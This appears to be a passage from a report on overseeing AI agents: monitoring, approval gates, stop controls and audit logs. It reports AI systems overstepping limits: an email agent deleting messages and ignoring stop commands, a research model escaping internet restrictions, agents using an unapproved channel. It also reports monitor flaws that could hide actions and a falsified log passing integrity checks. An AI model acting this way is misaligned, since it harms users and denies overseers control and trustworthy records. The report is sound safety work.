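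METR's figure may also overstate how much the system read, since eligible traffic can still escape monitoring. The reviewers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their recent actions from the monitor, and two settings that could turn off monitoring for new agents. CNA reports no finding that agents had used the flaws.

The review was limited. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. The public received only a summary of their 61-page report to OpenAI, and the company could remove sensitive information from that summary. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its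 production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

Stated coverage has since grown. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the August rules require monitoring for all reinforcement-learning training and all evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, a more capable model, they also require it for all other uses that involve tools. In September, OpenAI listed universal monitoring of full runs, including reasoning, among its internal protections for GPT-6 Astra. Nobody outside the company has published a coverage estimate for the expanded system.

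### Why most flags can be false

Even a monitor with good accuracy and full coverage can produce mostly false flags if violations are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It then produces:

- 100 × 0.90 = 90 true flags
- 999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 false flags

Only about one flag in 57 is real. At five minutes per flag, a person would need more than 420 hours to review them all. For half the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, less than a fiftieth of what it was.

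A score like Guan and colleagues' doesn't reflect this problem. They chose it because it stays the same when violations become rarer, so it suits comparisons between models that misbehave at different rates. The monitor in the example scores 0.90 × 0.995, or about 0.90. A monitor that caught 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones would score 0.98, but on the same traffic it would produce about 10,000 false flags, twice as many as the first monitor, and only nine more true ones. A company choosing a monitor needs to know roughly how common violations are in its own traffic as well as the monitor's score.

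A second stage can reduce the workload. Suppose an investigator rereads all the flagged actions with more context, keeps 90% of the true flags and dismisses 95% of the false ones. People would then receive 81 true flags and about 250 false ones, so roughly one in four would be real. But the system would miss 19 harmful actions instead of 10. A company that reports only the first stage's catch rate therefore overstates how many violations reach a person. Anthropic, for example, has reported how often its monitors flag invented records of attacks, but not how many of those flags would get through the later filters.

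The number of false flags also depends on how much the monitor judges at once. If the million actions form 20,000 runs of 50 actions each, and the monitor gives one verdict per run, a false alarm rate of 0.5% produces about 100 false flags. But a monitor may be less accurate when it reads 50 actions at once, and it can't flag anything until the run has ended. Classifiers that inspect every token can react early, but they make so many judgements that even a tiny false alarm rate would send many harmless cases to the next stage.

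### Monitors that miss the same violations

A company might add a second monitor to catch what the first one misses. How much this helps depends on whether the two monitors tend to miss the same violations. Let m₁ and m₂ be their miss rates and r the correlation between their misses, where 0 means that one monitor's misses are unrelated to the other's and 1 means that they always miss together. The share of violations that both miss is

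m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

The first term is what the joint miss rate would be if the monitors were independent. The second is the covariance of their misses, the amount that correlation adds.

If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the correlation between their misses, r, is 0.5, both will miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. In the earlier example of 100 harmful actions, adding the second monitor would then reduce the number missed from 10 to 5.5, instead of to 1.

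A weaker monitor can therefore be the better addition. If the second monitor misses 30% of violations but its misses are independent of the first's, the two together miss 3%, compared with 5.5% when the second monitor is strong but its misses are correlated with the first's. Adding a second monitor also increases false alarms. If the company follows up a flag from either monitor, and each independently flags 0.5% of harmless actions, the number of false flags roughly doubles to 10,000.

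Language models tend to give the same wrong answers, which is a reason to expect two monitors to miss the same problems. The 60% rate of matching wrong answers that Reid and colleagues cite comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). That rate is for a set of 71 models, and wrong answers picked at random would have matched 33% of the time. In a larger set of 349 models with more answer choices, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Upgrading both monitors could therefore make each one better but also make their misses more similar.

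The 60% measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong, so it can't be used as r, which measures how often they are wrong together. A third test in the study comes closer to measuring r. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. Part of this may come from the human ratings, since an odd rating by a person makes every model appear wrong in the same direction. Nobody has shown that monitors' misses are correlated to the same degree, but an r of 0.5 is not an extreme assumption.

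Kim, Garg and colleagues had models judge other models' answers by comparing them with their own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked wrong answers as right when their own answers were the same. They also underrated more accurate models. A supervisor can therefore pass an error that it shares with a worker, or send back correct work.

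Using a different model as the monitor reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. An OpenAI researcher said in March that the company has several monitors read each run, including older models. This makes sense if the older models catch enough of what newer ones miss to make up for their lower accuracy. An ordinary program's errors may overlap even less with a language model's. A script that compares each glove order with the past year's orders doesn't examine the agents' reasoning, but an error that two language models share wouldn't affect it.

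Companies can estimate how often all their monitors miss the same violation by planting known violations in their records and counting those that no monitor flags. Comparing a monitor's flags with employees' reports is a weaker test, because employees mostly report what is easy to notice, and the comparison leaves out subtle violations that both they and the monitor missed. OpenAI reported a comparison of this kind in March, when it said its monitor had flagged everything employees had reported on their own.

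## Human approval gates and stop controls

A monitor can flag a harmful action, but a person or program still has to block it or stop the agents. An approval gate pauses execution before a chosen action until a person accepts, changes or rejects it. A stop control halts agents that are already running, limiting their further actions.

### One held action

*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham et al., 2026) describes an approval gate in CUGA, IBM's open-source agent. CUGA acts by writing code. Software outside the model scans that code and pauses the run if it finds a call to a listed tool, such as one that changes a database. In a demonstration, a reworded request got past an earlier filter and the agent wrote code to delete a database. The gate held the code until a person decided whether to approve it.

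A gate on the hospital's glove order might work as follows:

1. The purchasing agent proposes an order for 2,000 boxes. A rule holds any order above 500, so the software doesn't send it.
2. The software saves the state of the run, including the conversation, the plan and the exact pending call. The agent can then wait for hours, even if the computer restarts.
3. A manager receives a summary showing the item, quantity, price and supplier.
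4. The manager approves the order, changes it to 200 boxes or rejects it with a reason.
5. The software sends the approved order, or returns the rejection to the agent, and the run resumes from the saved state.

The manager's ability to catch the mistake depends largely on the summary. If the purchasing agent writes it, the summary may repeat the agent's error and say that the order restores normal stock. The gate is safer if it builds the summary from the pending call and adds figures from another source, such as last month's order. The software must also send exactly the call that the manager approved.

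Waiting for approval is also a problem because the other agents keep working, and one of them may have bought gloves elsewhere by the time the manager answers. The software should therefore recheck important facts before it sends the order, and treat an unanswered request as a rejection.

CUGA's policy system raised task success by 15 to 37.7 percentage points across two benchmarks and three models, but that result doesn't show how well approvals work. Shlomov and colleagues broke down the gains on one benchmark and attributed them to other parts of the system, such as refusing unsupported requests and warning the agent about unreliable tools.

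### Choosing which actions to hold

If a gate holds every action, the agents save their owner little work. Designers usually hold actions that are hard to reverse or that affect someone outside the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a detailed example. In auto mode, a classifier built on a language model replaces the person at most gates, but Anthropic still had to choose which actions to check. It sorted them into three tiers:

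- Tools that only read or search run without a check.
- Edits to files inside the project also run, because version control lets the user review and reverse them.
- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the creation of sub-agents.

The classifier applies more than 20 default rules for blocking actions. They cover irreversible loss, data leaks, weakened security, reliance on untrusted code or services, and actions that bypass review or affect other people's work. For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only local copies. The rules would block this because the request was vague and the deletion was irreversible.

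A list of tool names is easy to enforce but works badly for general-purpose tools. A shell command can list files or erase them, so a gate has to examine what the command would do. Anthropic suspends any user setting that would let an agent run arbitrary scripts, because those scripts would skip the classifier.

Delegation needs its own check because the lead agent's instruction takes the place of the user's request inside a sub-agent, so a task that no person wanted can look fully authorised. Anthropic's classifier therefore reviews the task when the lead agent delegates it and can refuse it. The classifier also reviews the sub-agent's whole action history after the sub-agent finishes, but this second review only attaches a warning to the result.

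### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, posted on X about connecting an agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to TechRadar's *Enterprise AI governance cannot live in a prompt*, she had tested it for weeks on a small practice inbox without trouble. She then gave it her main inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. The agent deleted and archived more than 200 emails. It ignored the stop commands she typed from her phone, so she ran to her computer and killed the process.

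The TechRadar column is an opinion piece by the chief evangelist of Kore.ai, which sells software for running agents in companies. It attributes the failure to compaction, in which software shortens the older part of a long conversation to make room for new material. In this account, the larger inbox triggered compaction, and the software compressed the part of the conversation that contained the instruction to wait. The agent later told Yue that it remembered the instruction, which counts against this explanation, but a model's account of its own memory is weak evidence.

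Whatever the cause, Yue's instruction existed only in the prompt. The agent had permission to delete email, and no software intercepted its proposed deletions before they reached the mailbox. A software gate would have held the first deletion even if the instruction had vanished from the agent's context. Her stop commands had the same weakness, because they were messages that the model had to read and follow. Killing the process worked because it didn't depend on the model following an instruction.

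The practice inbox was also too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of successful tests did not reveal that failure. An approval gate on each email would have prevented the damage but might have required Yue to make more than 200 decisions.

### What approval rates show

People who have to approve many actions may stop reading the requests, which is called approval fatigue. The most often quoted evidence is the figure in Anthropic's account of auto mode that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission to act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

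A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove careless review. Suppose an agent asks for 1,000 approvals, of which 20 are for harmful actions. A perfect reviewer rejects those 20 and approves 98%. A reviewer who rejects 20 requests at random also approves 98%, but on average catches fewer than one of the harmful actions. Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were harmful. Anthropic says most of the approval prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

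Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off. A gate that interrupts too often can therefore fail to protect users because they turn it off.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This may be because plans contain more to disagree with, but a company could reasonably ask people to review a few plans instead of hundreds of commands. Software would still have to check the agents' later actions against the approved plan, or the approval would become another rule that exists only in the prompt.

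### How often people and classifiers miss harmful actions

Anthropic tested human reviewers by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

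The testers also became less careful as sessions went on, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's catch rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

Anthropic has also published error rates for an earlier version of its classifier, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table combines the two sets of results. A dash means the test could not measure that kind of error.

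| Test | Reviewer | Miss rate | False denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,053 planted dangerous commands | Paid testers | 86.4% | – |
| The same commands | Classifier | 11% | – |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | Earlier classifier | 17% | – |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Earlier classifier | 5.7% | – |
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Earlier classifier | – | 0.4% |

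The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for self-undermining behaviour, because those agents were trying to help and no attacker was involved. With only 52 cases, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

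The earlier classifier works in two stages. The first is fast and missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. The second rechecks whatever the first flags, which cut wrongly blocked calls to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted more missed violations in exchange for fewer interruptions, but an owner with more to lose from a violation might accept more interruptions to catch more of them.

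The study of paid testers probably exaggerates how badly people would protect their own systems. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to support making auto mode the default. Still, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

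These testers would have added little as a second check. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so 110 would still have got through with both checks in place.

Anthropic's evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and a model graded the harm.

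Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. This is consistent with the study if the reviewer has time, knows the system and sees few requests, because the study measured something closer to routine clicking.

### How many reviewers a group needs

A group of agents can produce requests faster than people can consider them. Suppose a company runs 200 agents and its gates hold 30 actions per agent each hour. At 20 seconds per review, the work comes to

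200 × 30 × 20 = 120,000 seconds, or about 33 hours.

Every hour the agents run requires 33 hours of review, so the company would need about 33 people reviewing without pause. In practice it would need more, because people take breaks and requests arrive in bursts.

In 20 seconds, a reviewer can read the glove order but can't have someone recount the stock. At two minutes per review, the company would need 200 reviewers, one for each agent. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each request reaches the fiftieth in under 17 minutes, and testers in Anthropic's study were catching very little by that point.

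The company could instead hold fewer actions for approval. One person working without pause can review 180 actions an hour, so that person could cover all 200 agents only if each averaged fewer than one held action an hour. Narrower permissions don't necessarily help. Parkinson and colleagues argue that they lead to more requests for extra access, and that users tend to grant broad access so that work can continue. In their elastic scheme, the owner receives one combined request when an agent's budget runs out, but nobody has tested whether people review such requests more carefully.

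A classifier can also review actions first. If it released 99% of the 6,000 hourly requests, one person could review the remaining 60 in 20 minutes, but would never see the harmful actions that the classifier released by mistake. Auto mode sends even fewer cases to people. A blocked agent first looks for a safer way to continue, and the software refers the decision to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is available, the software ends the process.

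Even a careful reviewer usually judges one action at a time, so they can miss harm that agents cause jointly, such as the leak of payment histories in the renewal task. An approval gate for multiple agents therefore needs to show the reviewer where the information behind an action came from, which requires a record like FORGE's dependency graph.

### What different stop controls halt

A company can stop agents at several points, and some of their activity may continue after each.

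| Stop control | What it halts | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Message to the agent | Nothing, unless the model complies | Everything |
| Ending the agent's process | That agent's loop | Sub-agents and jobs on other computers |
| Revoking credentials | New calls that need them | Calls under way and services with cached permissions |
| Refusing model output | New decisions by the models in that job | Scripts and other programs already running |

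OpenAI chose the last of these for Control Room, which it announced on 9 November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks and stops model workloads across the company's research infrastructure. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation. The job's code obtains a unique ID from Control Room.
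2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitoring system decides to stop the job, it sends the ID to Control Room, which records the job as terminated.
5. The engine refuses the job's later requests, so its models produce no further output.

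OpenAI enforces shutdown commands in the inference engine, so they don't depend on the research code. It chose the engine because research code varies between teams and changes often, while all model output passes through a smaller set of uniform software. One ID can cover several models, so a single command can stop a group of agents. If Control Room fails, the engines reject every request.

OpenAI's kill switch stops output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the delay occurs because the system caches authorisations to handle the volume of requests, and that OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of the system, and no figures on how often it has stopped jobs or how many of those stops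 were false alarms.

### Actions before a halt

The 35 seconds begin only once someone, or some program, has decided to stop the job. The number of actions that agents take before they halt is

actions = rate × (time to alert + time to decide + time to stop).

Suppose a group takes one action a second. OpenAI's monitoring system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and they may take another 30 minutes to decide. With 35 seconds to stop, the group takes

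1 × (1,800 + 1,800 + 35) = 3,635 actions.

This sum is illustrative. Real alerts may come much sooner, and the total leaves out anything the agents did before the monitor detected a problem. In this example, pausing the group automatically at the alert would prevent 1,800 of the 3,635 actions, while cutting the final delay to zero would prevent only 35.

In September 2026, an OpenAI research model got around its internet restrictions and reached an external chatbot. NDTV reports that the monitoring system detected this and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. OpenAI said this caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped. The run continued until someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Control Room provides a more reliable way to carry out a decision, but staff still need to know who makes that decision and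 when.

Automatic stops avoid the delay but also interrupt legitimate work. In the earlier monitoring example, only one flag in 57 was real, so stopping at every flag would halt 56 harmless actions for each harmful one. A company can reduce the disruption by pausing a run, saving its state and letting a person decide whether to resume it. It could end a run immediately only for the most serious alerts.

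### What stopping cannot undo

Neither stopping an agent nor checking its work afterwards can reverse an action such as sending an email. Stopping it can also leave a task half finished. If the hospital stops its payment agent after the bank has sent the money but before the agent records the payment, another agent may pay the same invoice again.

Other effects may continue outside the stopped group. A supplier's agent will keep filling an order that the hospital's agent placed before halting. Agents that have stored a false claim will use it again when they restart. Control Room is also limited to output that passes through OpenAI's research engines, so it could have stopped the model in the September incident but not the external chatbot the model had reached.

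Recovery therefore needs other measures, such as backups, cancellation periods, and a record of what each agent had started. Delaying actions can also help. If the hospital's email system held outgoing messages for ten minutes, a stop within that time could still block them.

### The EU AI Act and the US guide

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

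Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. It applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, so it probably wouldn't cover an agent that buys gloves. In an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, the EU postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

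The requirement for effective oversight is open to interpretation. A company could give a reviewer every control the article requires and still send that person 180 requests an hour. Anthropic's study suggests that such a reviewer would miss most dangerous actions.

US agencies have published more specific advice on stopping agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision. NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Before an incident, the agencies recommend that organisations:

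- write a policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, and build software to enforce it automatically;
- build ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly;
- limit communication between agents to intended channels;
- close off ways for agents to copy a model or run one without monitoring;
- practise their response in drills.

Deciding on responses in advance could have prevented the confusion in OpenAI's September run. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* summarises the agencies' advice on how to respond. Organisations should cut off the agent automatically and, if the incident is serious enough, suspend similar training runs or tests. They should also disable any credentials the agent may have used, rebuild affected systems from verified copies, and look for anything the agent left behind that would let it return. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*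 adds that work should resume only when the organisation's leadership is satisfied.

The agencies define a control incident as a significant action that agents take without instruction and that compromises the operator's policies or controls. This covers agents that exceed their authority without an attacker's involvement. It excludes actions caused by planted instructions, and it would also exclude a mistake such as the order for 2,000 boxes if the agent broke no rule.

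In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at Mitiga objects that NIST's advice neglects organisations whose systems are entered by other people's agents. Mitiga sells security services, but the objection is sound because an affected company can't use the developer's stop control. It can only refuse the agent's requests, revoke any access it granted, and rely on its own logs to find out what the agent did.

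## Recording and structuring the messages between agents

Stop controls don't record what the agents have already done. A week later, anyone investigating the order for 2,000 boxes of gloves has to rely on whatever the agents' software recorded. Those records are an audit trail if they are good enough to reconstruct the sequence of actions, messages and decisions.

### What a useful record holds

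*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes one structured entry for each action an agent takes. The table lists its main fields, with a trace identifier added.

| Field | In the glove order | What an investigator can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Purchasing agent, with its software version | Which of several agents on one account acted |
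| Delegated authority | May place orders for the supplies manager | Whether the agent exceeded its authority |
| Message | Full text of the stock agent's request | What one agent asked another to do |
| Inputs and their origin | Stock database, read at 9:02 | Whether the agent made an error or received it |
| Action | Item, quantity, supplier and result | What changed outside the system |
| Policy decision and version | Allowed under version 12 | Whether the rules in force at the time permitted it |
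| Trace identifier | T-481 | Which entries belong to the same task |

Bindschaedler and colleagues record the model's proposed call separately from the command that ran, because the two differ if a person edits the call at an approval gate. They leave out the model's reasoning, which raises privacy questions and which some providers forbid customers to log. This omission is a drawback because monitors do better when they can read the reasoning.

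Here is a short trace of the glove order. All three entries carry the identifier T-481.

| Entry | Agent | Input and its origin | Message or action | Policy decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stock | Stock database: 200 boxes needed | To purchasing agent: "We need 2,000 boxes" | Allow, version 12 |
| 2 | Purchasing | Entry 1 | Orders 2,000 boxes | Allow, version 12 |
| 3 | Payment | Entry 2 and the supplier's invoice | Pays for 2,000 boxes | Allow, version 12 |

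An investigator works back from the payment. The invoice matches the order and the order matches the message, but the message doesn't match the database, so the stock agent introduced the error. If the software had recorded only what each agent produced, the investigator couldn't have told whether the stock agent or the database was wrong.

The identifier has to persist through each handoff, so ordinary software should copy it into every message instead of relying on a model to repeat it. A supplier's system may well create its own identifier. Bindschaedler and colleagues link the two systems' records by including in the receiving agent's entry a fingerprint of the requesting agent's entry for that request.

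### Handoffs with required fields

The stock agent's message was free text, so the purchasing agent could not tell where the number came from. A structured handoff replaces free text with a form, which here might require an item, a quantity, a unit and the record that supports the quantity. Software checks the form before delivering it. If the supporting record is missing, the software returns the form to the stock agent, and the purchasing agent does not start. With free text, the next agent would probably guess the missing information, as the booking agent did with the departure airport.

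A form also allows further checks. Once the message names its supporting record, a few lines of code can look it up, find 200 instead of 2,000, and stop the order.

The evidence that structured handoff forms reduce failures is weak. No controlled test appears to have compared how often the same agents fail at the same tasks with and without them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites the failure counts by Cemri and colleagues as evidence that poor coordination and system design do as much harm as errors by individual models. This suggests that handoffs are worth improving, but not that a form would improve them. Shekkizhar and colleagues provide more direct evidence with their finding that agents check claims when a protocol forces them to, but this doesn't show that requiring agents to fill in a field would have the same effect.

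A model that has to fill in a source field may invent a source, and an invented file name there looks more reliable than a vague sentence. The form should therefore accept "unknown" as an answer that stops the task, and software should check that any source named exists.

Developers also need to log the messages that a format check rejects. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent that accepts one tool call per turn, fails to do this. When the model sends three calls, the software rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor its own rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made, and nothing in the record showed that they were missing.

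### What a hash chain proves

A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character gives a different fingerprint, and finding another text with the same one is not feasible. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the previous fingerprint:

h(n) = H(entry(n), h(n−1)).

If someone later changes "2,000" to "200" in entry 1, then h(1), h(2) and h(3) all change. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find that the stored fingerprints no longer match. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. Schneier and Kelsey later adapted it to logs on computers that an attacker might take over.

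Whoever controls the whole log could change entry 1 and recalculate every fingerprint after it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) notes that this can be detected only by comparing the log with a fingerprint stored elsewhere. Another company or a time-stamping service could hold that fingerprint. Bindschaedler and colleagues put their fingerprints on a public blockchain, which suits two companies that haven't agreed on a third party to trust. Their system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and publishing the fingerprints cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. On synthetic workloads, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms.

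An intact chain with an outside copy proves that nobody has changed the entries since that copy was made, but not that the entries were true or that the log is complete. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by making aider, a coding tool, falsify its own record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check. The stock agent's false message in the glove trace would pass the same check.

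### A second, independent record

To find missing or invented entries, an auditor needs a record that the agents' own software didn't write. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a firm's signed agent log verifies correctly and contains three emails, but the mail gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao judges the fourth email "undecidable" until another record shows who sent it.

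Some claims are much easier to disprove than to support. If a firm claims that a person approves every external email an agent sends, one such email with no logged approval disproves the claim, as long as the approval log is complete. Supporting the claim requires independent evidence about every email the agent sent.

Dai and colleagues tested a second record on coding agents, kept by software separate from the agent's own. It logged every exchange with the model, every process the agent started and every file it changed. Comparing this record with the agent's own exposed 64 of 66 planted alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The researchers had fixed the comparison rules before these runs. Language models given only the agent's record did much worse, and the one that best told altered records from clean ones noticed about half of the alterations.

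In a harder experiment, the software reported a failed test as passed to both the model and the record, so the log of model traffic contained the same false result. The process log still had the test's real exit code, which revealed the false result in all 11 runs where one was reported. A hospital could similarly check the agents' messages against the stock database's own log.

These results are still the best evidence here, though they come from single agents on tasks of at most seven minutes. Current products fall well short of what the results suggest is needed. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

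### Why it is hard to say which agent failed

Researchers who study failure attribution usually look for the decisive error, the step whose correction would have made the run succeed. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that several steps can meet this definition, and benchmarks use the earliest. In the glove trace, the earliest such step is the stock agent's message.

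If the software saves an incomplete record, it may be impossible to identify the decisive step in a failed run. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs that includes each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. With full records, their best method that only reads the record named the responsible agent in 65.9% of runs and the decisive step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, the figures dropped to about 54% and 17%. The researchers also judged that at least 21% of the failures in an older dataset couldn't be attributed reliably from outputs alone.

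**Even with a complete record, it can be hard to find the step that caused a failure.** *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, with a median of 48 steps after the one that caused the failure. In one travel-planning run, an agent treated a nightly hotel price as the total for two nights. Later checks corrected a separate arithmetic error in the budget but not the hotel price. The best method found the exact step in 24.1% of runs. It named the responsible role in 51.1%, but always naming the role most often at fault in each kind of task would have been right in 40.3%.

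That method compares suspect steps with the logged instructions that preceded them to see whether an agent introduced an error or inherited it. This is another reason to record handoffs. However, the researchers changed several things at once, so the method's 13.2% gain over the next best method doesn't measure the value of handoff records alone.

A failed run often has no single step that experts agree was decisive. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked the failing steps in 289 runs and disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For instance, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code.

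Researchers even define the decisive step in a failure differently. Suppose a supervisor should have checked the glove order and didn't. Zhang and colleagues' definition picks out the stock agent's message, because it introduced an error that nobody repaired. Chen and colleagues' definition picks out the supervisor's missed check, because the run was still recoverable until then. The hospital should fix both, but it can't determine from a log which deserves more blame.

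Harm that agents cause jointly may have no decisive step. If two agents each leak the same customer's payment history, correcting only one still leaves a leak. When trading agents gradually settle into dividing a market, there may be no single message whose correction would restore competition.

### How well models find the decisive step

In 2025, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When* introduced Who&When, a dataset of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method at the time identified the agent responsible for the failure in 53.5% of runs and the decisive step in only 14.2%.

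Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report some of the highest step scores published since. In *ReCast*, they pass the record through an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, and train a small network to find the decisive step from the model's internal activity instead of asking the model for an answer.

| Benchmark | Random guess | ReCast |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically built teams | 16.4% | 45.4% |
| Who&When, hand-built teams | 5.8% | 33.3% |
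| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent runs | 12.6% | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One runs | 5.9% | 27.0% |
| Who&When Pro | 25.7% | 91.4% |

The 91.4% is a rate for artificial failures, not real ones. *Who&When Pro* creates each failure by replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error, so the step where the failure began is known. These runs average only 7.5 steps, and Jin and colleagues trained their network on other runs from the same benchmark. On failures that arose naturally in Who&When and TraceElephant, they found that step in 27% to 45% of cases.

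The low scores are due to benchmarks that accept only one answer, according to In and colleagues. When they sampled several answers from each model, the answers matched the various experts' views quite well. Zhang and colleagues' runs partly support this explanation, because pairs of human annotators working on them chose the same step only 40.3% of the time. A model that scores 24.1% is therefore closer to human performance than it looks, though agreement between two people and accuracy against a final label are different measures. An owner shouldn't discipline a supplier or retrain an agent based on one model's answer.

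### Running the failure again

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that labelling a finished transcript cannot separate what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. To test a cause, an investigator has to restore the system to an earlier point, change one thing the agent sees and let it continue. In the glove case, that means changing "2,000" to "200" in the message. If the purchasing agent then orders 200 boxes, the message was probably the cause, but if it still orders 2,000, the investigator has to look for another cause.

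Restoring the earlier point is difficult because a saved copy can omit something that affects the rest of the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each one and compared it with the original run. Depending on how often tools failed, 9 or 20 of the 24 diverged, even though repeated restorations agreed with each other. The saved copies lacked the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched. The test did not use a language model. Exact replay may be impossible with a model that a provider hosts, in which case the investigator would have to run both versions many times and compare their failure rates.

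Rerunning helps somewhat in practice. Chen and colleagues raised their step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% by rerunning the system from suspected steps.

### Limits of records, and the replies

A log can't prevent harm unless something acts on it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026, but Services Australia was not notified until 10 September. The solution is to connect the log to a control. FORGE's policy engine checks a log, in the form of a dependency graph, before each action, so the log can be used to stop a payment as well as explain one.

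Recording also covers only the channels that developers know about, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on a board that nobody had approved. Logging at the model would capture messages from any channel, because an agent can't act on a message until the model receives it. Someone would still have to notice the message in the record. Reid and colleagues add that messages between agents may drift into forms that people can't understand.

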